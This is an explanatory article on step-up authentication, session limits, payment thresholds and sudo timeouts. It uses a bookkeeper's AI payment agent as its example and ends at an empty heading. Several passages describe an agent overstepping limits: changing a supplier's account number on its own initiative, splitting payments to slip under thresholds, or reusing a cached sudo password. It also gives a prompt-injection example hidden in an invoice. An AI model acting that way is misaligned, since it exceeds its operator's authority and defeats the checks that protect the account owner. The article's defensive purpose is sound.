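# Step-up authentication and re-authentication before sensitive operations

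## What step-up authentication is and what it protects against

Step-up authentication means requiring stronger or more recent proof of identity before a particular operation. In online banking, for example, a customer can log in and read balances and old statements, but has to enter a code or touch a fingerprint sensor before transferring money out of the account. The bank asks for this even if it accepted the login minutes earlier, because an impostor can do far more harm by transferring money than by reading statements. A check that holds an operation back until the required authentication or approval arrives is called a gate.

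A bookkeeper at a small company might use an AI agent to prepare supplier payments. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that takes actions in other programs with little supervision. This one reads incoming invoices, matches them to the supplier list and drafts payments. Most of its mistakes would take a few minutes to fix, but changing a supplier's account number and paying 4,800 euros are more serious steps. Changing the account number looks like clerical work because it moves no money, but every later payment to that supplier goes to the new account. The *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, which the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) writes for software developers, lists changing payment details among the critical actions that call for a new proof of identity.

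### Authentication, authorization and the three factors

Authentication checks who is making a request, and authorization determines what that person may do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the most detailed public rules on authentication. It writes them for government systems, but anyone may adopt them. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) describes authentication as establishing that whoever is trying to reach a service controls the secrets used to prove an identity there. NIST's *Glossary* defines authorization as a decision to grant access. The bookkeeper's bank authenticates her when it checks her password and code, and authorizes her when it looks up whether she may pay suppliers and up to what amount. If a stranger passes for the bookkeeper, the stranger can pay out 4,800 euros even though every authorization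 rule works as designed.

A service can observe only whether someone controls the secrets. Temoshok and colleagues concede that few technical controls can detect a person who willingly gives credentials to someone else, and their rules are not designed to. If a bookkeeper types her password into her software agent's settings, the bank can no longer tell whether she or the agent is entering it.

Proofs of identity come in three kinds, called factors: something the person knows, such as a password; something the person has, such as a phone or a security key; and something the person is, such as a fingerprint. An attacker can guess a password or watch someone type it, steal or clone a device, or build a replica of a fingerprint. Combining factors helps because the attacker then has to succeed twice by different means. OWASP points out that a password plus a security question does not count as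 two factors, because both are things the person knows. NIST requires a biometric to be used together with a physical authenticator (the device or software that produces the proof).

A passkey is a newer kind of proof, and many of the mechanisms described later depend on it. It is a pair of keys that work at only one service. The service stores the public key, and the person's authenticator holds the private one. At each login, the service sends a fresh random challenge, the authenticator signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature against the public key. Because the challenge changes each time, a recorded signature can't be reused. The authenticator also selects the key by the site's domain name, under a web standard called WebAuthn, so a look-alike site can't obtain a signature that the real one would accept. This makes passkeys phishing-resistant, since the protection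 doesn't depend on the person noticing that a site is false. A six-digit code is not phishing-resistant, because the bookkeeper can type it into a false site and the attacker can pass it on to the real one before it expires.

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, in the edition of July 2025, ranks logins by strength:

- AAL1 gives basic confidence and needs only one factor, from a wide range of methods.
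- AAL2 gives high confidence and needs two different factors, and the service must offer a phishing-resistant option.
- AAL3 gives very high confidence and needs two factors, phishing resistance, and a private key that nobody can copy out of its hardware.

A passkey that synchronises between a person's devices therefore cannot reach AAL3, since synchronising means copying the key.

### What remains after the login

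The levels rate the login itself. Afterwards, the service relies on something weaker. It gives the person's software a secret, usually a browser cookie, which the software sends with every request. A session is the period during which the service accepts that secret. NIST's *Session Management* describes a session as being between software and a service, rather than between a person and a service. It adds that cookies are not authenticators. A cookie links a request to an earlier login, and anyone who has a copy can usually send requests that the service will link to the same login.

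Sessions spare people from having to authenticate at every click. When people do have to, they find workarounds, such as storing the PIN in the software, and the service then receives proofs that no longer show anyone's intent. Services close sessions after a set time to limit the exposure. But a strong login does not protect the session that follows, because a bookkeeper who logs in at AAL3 with a hardware key can end up with much the same kind of browser cookie as one who logs in with a weak password.

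An access token is a credential that lets an application call a service on someone's behalf, usually under the OAuth standard. The bookkeeper agrees once to let her agent use the accounting service and the bank, and the agent receives a token for each. A companion credential, the refresh token, lets the agent obtain new access tokens without asking her again. Both can remain valid long after she has closed her browser.

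### Re-authentication and step-up

Re-authentication means repeating some or all of a login during an open session, mainly to check that the same person is still there. NIST defines it as confirming the person's continued presence and intent to be authenticated. The usual concern is that someone has walked away without logging out. Step-up authentication is for cases where the existing proof of identity may not be strong enough for what the user does next. NIST uses the term for raising a session to a higher assurance level.

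Suppose the bookkeeper logged in with only a password, at AAL1. If the accounting service later has her type the password again, it gets fresh evidence of the same strength, and the session stays at AAL1. If it also requires a code from her phone, the session can rise to AAL2. Retyping the password may be enough for reading invoices, but it probably isn't enough for entering a new supplier account number, because anyone who had learned the password would pass.

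A single prompt often serves both to strengthen authentication and to renew it. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, observe that services require different authentication strength or recentness depending on the request, and they call both cases step-up. This broader sense is more useful for payments. A bookkeeper who logged in at AAL3 this morning is already at the highest level, but the bank may still have good reason to require fresh authentication before it sends 4,800 euros.

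### Four ways to get past a login

The oldest threat is someone else using an account left logged in, as when the bookkeeper leaves her desk or forgets to log out of a shared computer. OWASP uses the shared computer to explain why a service should require the current password before changing it. Without that check, the next person to use the computer could change the password and lock the owner out.

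A thief who steals a session cookie or access token does not need physical access to the victim's computer. The thief can load the cookie into another browser, and the service continues the session without checking a password or key. Temoshok and colleagues warn that hijacking a session after login can do damage similar to an attack on the login. NIST (2026) finalized separate guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Cross-site request forgery is a related attack that does not require stealing the cookie. A malicious page makes the victim's browser send a request to a bank where a session is open, and the browser attaches the cookie as usual. NIST's example is a large transfer that the victim triggers by clicking a link in an email.

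Malware on the bookkeeper's machine is harder to deal with. It can use a security key she has left plugged in to authenticate an attacker somewhere else. Temoshok and colleagues recommend a hardware authenticator that needs a physical action, such as pressing a button, for each use. This stops malware from using the key unnoticed at night. It helps less during the day, when the malware can wait until she is about to press the button anyway, show her the payment she expects and send the bank a different one.

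The fourth threat is that software holding its owner's authority can act against the owner's wishes, without anyone stealing a credential. An attacker may cause this by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, an invoice might contain a line telling the agent to update the supplier's bank details. It can also happen without an attacker. If a payment fails, the agent might find another account number in an old email and change the supplier record to get the task done. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint document by NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, defines the serious form of this second case: an agent breaches its operator's limits by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary told it to take. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations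 that train and test highly capable agents, but they note that the practices may also apply to those who deploy them.

The bank can't tell whether an agent is following a planted instruction or acting on its own initiative, because in both cases the request carries a valid credential and comes from the usual software. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from CISA and partner agencies, describes compromised agents that use excessive permissions to approve payments while the audit logs look legitimate.

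### What a gate can establish

These threats have little in common technically, and no single check answers all of them. It helps to split what a gate can establish into four separate facts:

1. Presence: somebody is there and has just done something, such as touching a key.
2. Identity: that somebody is the right person.
3. Recency: the proof is new enough for the operation at hand.
4. Agreement: the person agreed to this exact operation, with this payee and this amount.

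An ordinary login doesn't show who is making a request an hour later, or whether the user agreed to it. Suppose a bookkeeper logs in to an accounting service at nine with a passkey and her fingerprint, which is as good a login as most companies will ever see. At ten the service receives a request to change a supplier's account number, with her cookie attached. The request doesn't show whether anyone is at the keyboard, or whether that person is the bookkeeper or a colleague. The only certainty is that the proof of her identity is an hour old. Her login also can't count as agreement to the change, because there was no change to agree to at nine. A stronger login at nine would not have solved any of these problems.

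The four facts can also hold or fail separately. A passer-by at an unattended desk can touch a security key, so the check there has to establish identity. Authenticators therefore report user presence (somebody acted) separately from user verification (the device checked a PIN, password or biometric). Almost any fresh proof will stop a thief with a stolen cookie, provided the thief cannot produce it or trick the bookkeeper into supplying it. When malware swaps the payee, the right person is present and her proof is seconds old. Only asking her to agree to the exact payment can expose the fraud, and only if she reads the details on a screen the malware does not control. When an agent acts on its own initiative, both presence and agreement are missing.

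Step-up authentication does not protect against a bookkeeper who wants to commit the fraud herself, because she would pass all four checks legitimately. Companies handle that risk in other ways, such as requiring a second person's approval.

### An access token is not a sign of presence

Agents carry access tokens. NIST says that a relying party (the service that accepts or refuses a proof) must not treat an access token as a sign that the person is present unless it has other signals. NIST's reason is that the token, and any refresh token that goes with it, may still be valid long after the session has ended and the person has left.

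An agent normally acts with a token its user granted earlier. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, note that OAuth is the primary method of authorizing agents under the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. So the bookkeeper's agent can send the bank a payment order for 4,800 euros at three in the morning with a genuine, unexpired token that she granted. If the bank assumed the bookkeeper herself was making the request, it would be wrong, although nobody had stolen or forged anything. Programs have held such tokens for well over a decade, but most of them did one predictable thing, like copying transactions overnight. Booth and colleagues expect agents to multiply both the number and the range of actions that software takes with limited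 supervision, and every added action makes it riskier to treat a token as proof that the user is making the request.

Better tokens solve only part of this problem. A NIST blog post on agents recommends protocols that make software prove it holds a key each time it uses a token, which makes a stolen token much less useful. But the bookkeeper's agent rightfully holds both the token and the key, so it would pass that test at three in the morning too. Narrow permissions help more. If the token only allows the agent to draft payments, the agent cannot send the 4,800 euros by itself, and sending becomes a natural point for the bank to call for the bookkeeper.

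How to make that decision reliably is still partly an open question. Booth and colleagues asked the industry how to bind an agent's identity to a human's, so that a person can authorize what the agent does. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that their paper drew more than 600 formal responses. As of November, NIST was still planning a project to demonstrate an answer.

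## Deciding which operations need fresh authentication

The first step is to list everything that people and software can do in the system. The list should name operations rather than screens, because most operations can be performed in several ways. The bookkeeper can change a supplier's account number on the accounting service's website, in its phone app, by importing a file or through her agent. Requiring fresh authentication only on the website would leave the other three routes open.

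### Rating the operations

Three questions sort the list:

1. Can somebody undo the operation, and how soon? A wrong invoice category takes seconds to correct, but a bank may never recover a payment once the recipient has moved the money on.
2. How much does it reach, in money, records or people?
3. Would it help an intruder lock out the owner or weaken another control?

An operation needs fresh authentication every time if it is permanent and has large effects, but not if it is easy to undo and has small effects. Small permanent operations, such as a 40-euro payment, are harder to classify, and money thresholds exist mainly for them. Downloading the whole payroll also counts as permanent, even though it only reads data, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

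A yes to the third question outweighs the answers to the other two. Changing the email address on the bookkeeper's account alters only one field, and she could change it back. But if the service doesn't require fresh authentication, an intruder with her stolen session cookie can change the address, request a password reset, receive the link at the new address and choose a new password. The intruder can then pass every check that relies on the password, including the one on payments, and the bookkeeper can't.

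Changes to passwords, authenticators, recovery details, an agent's permissions and the gate's own rules all carry the same risk, because each can weaken later controls. An intruder who registers a new passkey can answer every later demand for a passkey. Wider permissions can turn an agent that drafts payments into one that sends them. An intruder who raises the payment threshold from 500 to 50,000 euros can make any payment below the new limit without fresh authentication. A company that adds gates one at a time should therefore protect these changes before it protects payments. They are also rare, so protecting them adds few prompts.

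Software then has to apply the ratings to each request. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of Amazon Web Services' guidance on AI agents, recommends fixed rules for this. A language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent is unreliable for the task, because a planted instruction could lead it to label a dangerous request as low-risk. AWS accepts a model's assessment as an extra input if fixed rules check it.

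### What four organisations protect

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, calls its re-authentication check "sudo mode". One version of its help page, *Sudo mode*, gives four examples of sensitive actions: changing an email address, authorizing an outside application, adding an SSH key (which lets a computer connect without a password), and creating an access token or application. GitHub's reason is that each could let a new person or system into the account. A longer version adds deleting an account, changing team roles, and changing the rules that protect code. It also includes read-only actions such as viewing recovery codes, since anyone who has seen the codes can use them later.

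Authenticating once opens sudo mode for two hours, and each sensitive action restarts the two-hour period. Someone who performs one every ninety minutes could work from nine to five without authenticating again. Sudo mode also covers every sensitive action, not just the one the user authenticated for, so an intruder who takes over the session during that time can add an SSH key without having to authenticate.

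When a company manages its employees' GitHub accounts centrally, GitHub also can't prompt them to re-authenticate, because it holds no credentials for anyone except the user who set the system up. GitHub is previewing a fix that sends the person back to the company's own login service before the action goes ahead.

Microsoft Entra is a service that manages an organisation's accounts and controls who can log in to what. Administrators can attach extra conditions to certain permissions, which are then called "protected actions". Microsoft enforces these conditions when someone attempts the action rather than at login. For example, Microsoft suggests requiring a hardware key and a specially secured workstation before anyone deletes an access policy. Of the 19 permissions in the initial set, 18 concern access rules, such as which network locations count as trusted and how outside organisations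 connect. One of these covers the management of protected actions, so administrators can also require extra conditions for changing the protections.

The remaining permission is permanent deletion. Entra keeps most deleted objects in a recycle bin for 30 days, and only deleting them from the bin can be made to require fresh authentication. Making an operation reversible is often better than requiring fresh authentication for it, because an administrator who authenticates and then deletes the wrong object can still restore it. Microsoft advises leaving one emergency account outside the policy in case a mistake locks everyone out. That account needs strong protection of its own, since whoever controls it can skip the fresh authentication.

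OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard is a list of testable requirements for web applications. Version 5.0 sorts them into three levels, which now express relative risk, where they used to mean minimum, standard and advanced (Yardeni, 2026, *What's New in ASVS v5*). At level 2, the chapter on sessions (V7) requires full re-authentication before a user changes an email address, phone number, multi-factor settings or recovery information. Level 2 also requires users to authenticate again before ending other open sessions. Only level 3 requires further authentication or a second form of verification before highly sensitive transactions. A company that stops at level 2 would therefore protect a user's email address but might let that user make payments without further verification, which is too little for a system that pays suppliers.

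Apple had to deal with thieves who already held a valid credential. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026), they watched people type their passcodes, stole the phones, emptied bank accounts and turned off Find My, the service that locates a lost device. Asking for the passcode again would have achieved nothing. With Stolen Device Protection on, an iPhone away from familiar places such as home or work applies two stricter rules, which Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* sets out:

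- Using saved passwords, erasing the phone or making an Apple Cash transfer takes Face ID or Touch ID, and the passcode no longer works as a substitute.
- Changing the Apple Account password, the passcode or the enrolled face or fingerprint takes a biometric check, an hour's wait and a second biometric check.

The hour gives the owner time to mark the phone as lost. People can't avoid the delay by making the changes on Apple's account website, and turning the feature off away from a familiar place requires the same wait. In familiar places the passcode works as before unless the owner chooses otherwise, so the default setting gives little protection against a thief in the victim's own office. Apple enabled the feature by default in iOS 26.4, and 9to5Mac's *Stolen Device Protection now enabled by default for enterprise devices* reports that the same change reached company devices in iOS 26.4.1.

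GitHub and Entra don't handle a customer's supplier payments, so their lists of sensitive operations offer little guidance on payments. OWASP and Apple cover both payments and account changes, and they prioritize protecting control of the account over protecting spending. On an iPhone with Stolen Device Protection turned on, a transfer requires one biometric check and an Apple Pay purchase still accepts the passcode, while changing the account password requires two biometric checks an hour apart.

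### Money thresholds and running totals

Asking for authentication at every payment interrupts people for trivial sums, so banks and companies usually set a threshold. Suppose the bookkeeper's company requires fresh authentication above 500 euros. An intruder who wants 4,800 euros can then send ten payments of 480 euros without authenticating again, and software can do this in seconds. An agent may do the same without malicious intent if it learns that smaller payments go through and starts paying large invoices in instalments.

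A running total removes most of the benefit of splitting payments. The bank adds up the payments it has let through without fresh authentication over the past seven days, and requires authentication for any payment that would take the total above 2,000 euros. Four payments of 480 euros come to 1,920 and go through. A fifth would bring the total to 2,400, so the bank requires authentication for it. An older edition of the OWASP standard, which G5 Cybersecurity reprints, lists continuous small transfers among the attacks such limits should catch. The same chapter requires applications to reject steps that arrive faster than a person could perform them. That test is less useful now, because the bookkeeper's agent would fail it during routine work.

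If the total resets every Monday at midnight, an intruder can send four payments late on Sunday and four more a few minutes later, for 3,840 euros in all. A rolling window that covers the last seven days prevents this. The total also has to cover the whole account, because if each supplier or access token has a separate total, the intruder can spread the payments across them.

Ten payments that arrive at the same instant can get past even a correct limit. Each request may read the total as zero, pass the check and go through before any of the others has updated the figure. Yardeni demonstrated the same fault in a service that was meant to allow five attempts at a login code but let through 47 of 50. Requirement 15.4.2 of the standard is to make the check and the action that depends on it a single indivisible step. The bank would therefore reserve the 480 euros against the limit while checking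 it, before looking at the next payment.

Even then, a patient intruder can take up to 2,000 euros every week. The company should therefore set the limit only a little above its normal small payments, and somebody should review the weekly list. The limit also depends on the supplier records. If only existing suppliers can receive small payments without a check, an outsider can't profit from those payments without first changing a supplier's account number, so changing that number counts as weakening another control.

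### When another login adds little

Other measures are more effective than fresh authentication when an attacker can pass the check or when the legitimate user is making a mistake. Fresh authentication offers weak protection in the first case and doesn't help in the second.

A delay works when the owner is likely to notice the problem within hours and the operation can wait. It suits a new supplier account number, which can usually wait a day, but not a payment due this afternoon. Delays also inconvenience honest users. The University System of New Hampshire's *Mobile* help page warns that Apple's one-hour delay slows common troubleshooting, such as signing in and out of accounts. Changes that tighten security should skip the delay, because an owner who has spotted an intruder needs to lower a limit or withdraw an agent's permissions at once.

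Notifying the account owner takes almost no effort, but the notice has to go somewhere the intruder can't intercept it. When someone changes an email address, the service should write to the old one. Notices work best when the change is delayed or can be undone, because an owner who learns of an irreversible payment after it has been sent can usually do little about it.

A second approver helps when the first person is dishonest or deceived. If a forged letter persuades a bookkeeper that a supplier has moved banks, she will enter the new account number herself and pass any login check. Citi, which sells dual-approval controls to its business customers, argues that even diligent employees can make mistakes or fall for a fraud, and it lets companies limit dual approval to certain transaction types or amounts. The older OWASP standard, as G5 Cybersecurity reproduces it, called for step-up authentication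 in lower-value systems and separation of duties, meaning that no one person can complete a task alone, in high-value ones. The second approver has to check something independently, for instance by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. If nobody answers an approval request in time, AWS recommends escalating it to someone else or falling back to a safe default, typically blocking the operation.

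### Ten operations in the bookkeeper's system

The table applies the rating to a busy week in which every operation happens at least once. The counts are invented but plausible for a small company, and the second approver is the company's director.

| Operation | Times a week | Deciding reason | Gate |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Read a balance, statement or invoice | 150 | Changes nothing, small reach | None |
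| Correct an invoice's date or category | 60 | Easy to undo | None |
| Draft a payment | 31 | Moves no money | None |
| Send up to 500 euros to an existing supplier | 24 | Permanent but small | None while the seven-day total stays within 2,000 euros |
| Send more than 500 euros to an existing supplier | 7 | Permanent and large | Fresh authentication |
| Add a supplier or change its account number | 2 | Redirects later payments | Fresh authentication and the director's approval |
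| Delete records permanently | 1 | Impossible to undo | Fresh authentication |
| Change the login email, password, authenticators or recovery details | 1 | Can lock out the owner | Fresh authentication and a notice to the old address |
| Widen the agent's permissions | 1 | Weakens other controls | Fresh authentication and a notice to the director |
| Loosen a threshold or another gate rule | 1 | Weakens other controls | Fresh authentication, the director's approval and a one-day delay |

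If the company required fresh authentication for every operation, the bookkeeper would face 278 prompts a week, or about 56 every working day, and would soon approve them without reading. Under the chosen rules she gets 13 a week, fewer than three a day, and the director gets three requests for approval. This week's 24 small payments total 1,800 euros, which is below the limit on the running total, so they add no prompts. The total is still close enough to the limit that an intruder's first payment of 480 euros would trigger one.

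AWS's baseline for agents is stricter. Agents can read unattended, but a person must approve every change, with tighter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Here that would mean 128 approvals a week, 91 of them for corrections and drafts that the bookkeeper could easily reverse. AWS warns that reviewing everything leads to rubber-stamping, and it allows standing approvals for routine operations if each approval is narrowly limited and revocable.

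The exemption for small payments is a standing approval of this kind. It is the most debatable line in the table because it lets the agent send money with nobody present. A company that objects can require fresh authentication for all 31 payments and still have only 37 prompts a week, because most of the reduction comes from not prompting for reading, corrections and drafts.

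## Setting how long an authentication stays valid

When the bookkeeper pays three large invoices in a row, the bank can ask her to authenticate three times, or it can accept her first proof for the next few minutes. Accepting it saves her two prompts, but it also gives an intruder, or her own agent, a few minutes to send payments using a proof she gave for something else. Unix administrators have faced this trade-off for decades, because the command they use for administrative work does not require the password again for a short time after checking it.

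### How sudo remembers a password check

The command is sudo, which runs one other command with administrator rights. On Unix-like systems such as Linux and macOS, the administrator account goes by the name root and can change or delete almost anything on the machine. The person who looks after the company's accounting server works in an ordinary account and types sudo in front of the few commands that need more power, such as installing an update. ManKier's *sudoers*, an online copy of the program's manual, and *sudoers_timestamp(5)*, the manual page for its record file, describe the steps:

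1. Sudo looks for a valid record of an earlier password check.
2. If there is none, it asks for the user's own password and by default allows three tries.
3. When the password is right, sudo writes a record with the ID of the user whose password it checked, the ID of the terminal session, the time that session started, and the current time.
4. At the next command, sudo compares the time in the record with the current time. If the difference is below the timeout, it doesn't ask for a password.
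5. It then updates the time in the record, so the timeout starts again with every command.

Several of these fields exist because a simpler record was too easy to reuse. Sudo originally kept an empty file for each user and treated the file's modification time as the time of the check. Later versions added the terminal, then the session ID, so that the same user in another session couldn't reuse the record. The start time came last, and in most cases it stops a record from working after the user logs out and back in. Sudo also uses a clock that never runs backwards, if the system has one, because a user who can change an ordinary clock could set it back and keep using a five-minute record after it should have expired.

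The original sudo program keeps an authentication valid for 5 minutes by default. The Ubuntu 24.04 manual page *sudoers_timestamp* lists a default of 15 minutes. Arch Linux's *sudoers* manual page also lists 15 minutes for sudo-rs, a Rust rewrite of sudo that Ubuntu made its default in version 25.10. Administrators can change the value to zero to require authentication every time, or to a negative number to keep an authentication valid until the machine restarts. Tenable's security rule *5.2.6 Ensure sudo timestamp_timeout is configured* allows at most 15 minutes.

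### Who can use the record

A terminal is the window or connection in which someone types commands. Administrators can choose how widely a password check applies:

- **One record per terminal.** This is the default. A password typed in one window doesn't count in another.
- **One record per parent process.** The check covers commands that the same program started, usually the shell, which is the program that reads what the user types.
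- **One record for all sessions.** A password typed anywhere counts everywhere the user is logged in.

None of these settings identifies the person at the keyboard. Sudo checks once that somebody knows the password, then checks only where each later command comes from. While the record is valid, a colleague at the unlocked machine can use it, and so can a script or an AI coding agent running in the same terminal. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers sudo caching under *Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism*.

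Under sudo's default setting, a coding agent can use the record of a developer's password check if it runs commands in the terminal where she just entered her password. If the agent opens its own terminal, sudo asks for the password again. When an agent runs commands without a terminal, sudo matches the record by parent process. Commands that the agent starts directly share one record, but a command inside a new shell script has a different parent and needs its own password check. If sudo is set to keep one record for all sessions, the agent can use any recent check. A developer can cancel the record by typing `sudo -k` before she lets an agent work in her terminal.

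When an agent gets stuck at a password prompt, people are tempted to remove the prompt. In *Agent won´t accept sudo pass anymore*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, one reply recommends a rule that drops the password for apt, a program that installs software. Although the rule covers only apt, it gives an agent something close to full administrator rights, with no expiry. The sudo manual warns that a program running as root can start other programs, and software packages can run their own scripts during installation.

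*cc-sudo*, by the developer yasyf, instead requires a new touch for each command an agent runs as root on a Mac. The agent submits one command, and the Mac displays that exact command in a Touch ID prompt. The user's touch signs a fresh random value, and a helper program checks the signature before it runs the command.

### The 2025 sudo-rs flaw

An authentication record can also name the wrong user. Sudo normally requires the password of the person typing, but an administrator can configure it to require the password of the account that will run the command. Suppose a user may run commands as root and as a backup account with few rights, but knows only the backup account's password. When she enters it, sudo should record an authentication as the backup account.

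Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-64517* (2025) describes a flaw in sudo-rs that occurs when the `targetpw` option makes it ask for the target account's password. From version 0.2.5 until the fix in 0.2.10, sudo-rs recorded the ID of the user running the command instead of the ID of the account whose password they had entered. A user who had entered another account's password could then run a command as root in the same terminal without entering root's password. The flaw has a medium severity score of 4.4. It affected only systems with this option or a similar one that always asks for root's password, and it didn't let users into accounts that the rules denied them.

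Web services can make a similar mistake. If the bank stores only "authenticated at 10:02", a retyped password could satisfy a later rule that requires a security key. The bank also has to record the account and the authenticator used, and compare both with what the next operation requires.

### Choosing a timeout

Suppose the server's administrator works in eight bursts that start an hour apart. In each burst she runs five commands, one minute apart, so the last comes four minutes after the first. The table shows the number of times she is prompted for her password and the number of minutes during which any program in her terminal could use sudo without a password.

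| Timeout | Prompts | Minutes open | Minutes open after the last command of a burst |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 minutes | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 minutes | 8 | 48 | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 8 | 72 | 40 |
| 15 minutes | 8 | 152 | 120 |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 484 | 452 |

With a five-minute timeout, the record stays valid during each four-minute burst and for five minutes afterward, a total of 72 minutes over the eight bursts. A fifteen-minute timeout more than doubles that total without saving a prompt. It would help only someone who often pauses for five to fifteen minutes. With a sixty-minute timeout, the record also outlasts the breaks between bursts, so one password keeps the terminal open for just over eight hours. The timeout should therefore be a little longer than the usual pause within a piece of work.

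These figures depend on sudo renewing the record at each command. A program that runs a harmless sudo command every four minutes can keep a five-minute record valid indefinitely, much as regular use extends GitHub's sudo mode. An agent that works steadily will do this as a side effect. Counting five minutes from the password check, regardless of later commands, would prevent this. The administrator would still get eight prompts, and the open time would fall from 72 minutes to 40.

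Time limits also work less well for fast software. In five minutes, the administrator runs about five commands, while an agent that runs one per second runs 300. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and permissions over long periods, describes a formal result by Parakhin that limits authority by the number of executions instead of by time. With this limit, the number of unauthorized operations does not depend on the agent's speed.

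A permission can also end with the task that needed it. In an example from *Lingering Authority* (2026), a coding agent has to carry a new setting from one source file into another. It starts with access to the first file and its test. The task's rules list the second file in advance, but a control system named Portico grants access to it only for the step that needs it. When the step ends, Portico withdraws the access and refuses any attempt to use it again. This works well if the software can reliably detect when a step has ended, which is easier for a file edit than for an open-ended job such as "sort out the overdue invoices".

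A timeout helps the bookkeeper less than it helps the server's administrator. She sends seven large payments a week, so if she sent them all in one sitting, a five-minute window could save her six prompts. But while the window was open, her agent could send a large payment to any existing supplier without another prompt. For large, irreversible operations like these, the bank should accept each proof only once. A short window makes more sense for frequent, reversible operations.

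### Windows: approving one program at a time

Windows grants administrator rights to a program rather than for a set time. Under User Account Control (UAC), an administrator's everyday programs run with limited rights. When a program needs more, Windows asks the user, and clicking "Yes" starts it with the account's full rights. Both kinds of program share the same account, files and settings, so malware with limited rights can tamper with something that a full-rights program later reads. Some Windows components also gain full rights without a prompt, and attackers have exploited them to bypass it.

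Microsoft designed Administrator Protection for Windows 11 as a stronger replacement. It puts administrator rights in a separate, hidden account with its own files and settings. The user approves a program with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan, and the rights last until that program closes. That can still be a long time. If a user approves a command window and lets an agent work in it, every command run there has administrator rights until somebody closes the window.

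James Forshaw of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown security flaws, found nine ways for a program to gain administrator rights without the user's approval. Microsoft fixed them. It released Administrator Protection in an optional update in October 2025, then disabled it that December because of a compatibility problem with applications. A company that wants to rely on the feature should therefore check that it is active on its machines.

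### NIST's limits for whole sessions

Sudo's timeout covers extra rights within a login, but the session as a whole also needs limits. NIST uses an inactivity limit, which runs from the user's last activity, and an overall limit, which runs from the last authentication even if the user stays active. Re-authentication resets both limits.

Inactivity limits are shorter because an unattended computer is easier to take over. NIST's *B.6 Session Management*, which explains the 2017 rules, gives the example of a user who goes to lunch. It also says that touching a security key isn't enough to resume a session at AAL2 or above, because the user may have left the key in the computer. The service has to ask for a password or a biometric.

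The 2025 edition relaxed several of the 2017 limits:

| Level | Overall limit, 2017 | Inactivity limit, 2017 | Overall limit, 2025 | Inactivity limit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | 30 days, recommended | None | 30 days, recommended | Optional |
| AAL2 | 12 hours, required | 30 minutes, required | 24 hours, recommended | 1 hour, recommended |
| AAL3 | 12 hours, required | 15 minutes, required | 12 hours, required | 15 minutes, recommended |

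AAL2 changed most because its overall and idle time limits both doubled and became recommendations, though a service must still set a definite overall limit at every level. Under NIST's 2017 rules, an AAL2 session ended after 30 idle minutes and the user had to log in again in full. Now a password or biometric can be enough to resume the session if the overall limit hasn't passed.

The longer limit also helps a thief. If the bookkeeper logs in at nine and somebody copies her session cookie at ten, the copy can work until nine the next morning under the 2025 limit, or until nine that evening under the 2017 one. Logging out when she goes home can stop the copy from working sooner, if the service then cancels the session. The inactivity limit may not help, because the thief's requests can look like her activity.

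Her agent can cause the same problem. If it uses her browser session to check for invoices every ten minutes, a service that counts every request as activity will keep the session open through lunch and into the evening. Giving the agent its own access token lets her session expire when she stops working.

Even when a session expires, the user may not have to log in again. Many companies use one login service for all their applications, and that service keeps its own session. When the bookkeeper's session with the accounting service expires, the accounting service sends her browser to the login service. If her session there is still active, the login service may send her straight back. NIST therefore leaves it to the application to decide whether the user actually re-authenticated. The application can require a sufficiently recent login, for example with the `max_age` parameter, and check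 the login time it receives.

### Device-bound sessions

A device-bound session makes a stolen cookie less useful by tying the login to one computer. When the bookkeeper logs in, her browser creates a key pair, like a passkey's, and keeps the private key in protected storage, where malware can't copy it as easily. The service issues a cookie that expires quickly, and the browser must sign a new challenge to get the next one. A thief can use a copied cookie until it expires but can't renew it from another computer.

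NIST describes Device Bound Session Credentials, a specification for this method, as an emerging technology. NIST allows services that use such protection to extend their session limits. It also allows the session to continue after the browser or computer restarts, which it advises against for ordinary cookies. The session must still end at its limit, even if the browser can prove that it holds the key.

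Device binding makes longer sessions safer against cookie theft, but malware on the bookkeeper's computer or an agent in her browser can still use the session.

### How often people should log in again

Microsoft warns in its Entra guidance that people who are frequently prompted for their credentials may start entering them without thinking, including into an attacker's fake prompt. Entra's default is a rolling window of 90 days, so regular use keeps postponing the next login. To end a session sooner, Microsoft relies on events such as a password change or an administrator disabling the account.

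The main argument for short sessions is that those events may never happen if nobody notices that a thief has copied a cookie. According to NIST's explanation of its older rules, a session secret is only a single factor, even after a two-factor login, and its short life reduces the risk. If a theft is equally likely at any point in a session, the thief has on average half the session's length left, which is 12 hours under a 24-hour limit and 15 days under a 30-day limit.

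How many more logins a shorter limit requires depends on the length of the user's working day. The bookkeeper works eight hours, so she logs in once a day under either a 12-hour or a 24-hour limit, but the 12-hour limit gives a thief half as much time. With a two-hour limit she would log in four times a day, or 20 times a week, and a thief would still have an hour on average to make a fraudulent payment, which takes seconds.

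A limit slightly longer than the working day is therefore sensible for her. A shorter limit would add many prompts and still leave time for fraud. Requiring her to authenticate again when she makes a payment protects the money better, provided the bank doesn't accept the morning's login instead.

Microsoft's warning also applies more to passwords than to passkeys, which are phishing-resistant. A company that still relies on passwords should switch to passkeys before it makes people log in more often.

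## Asking again when the context looks risky

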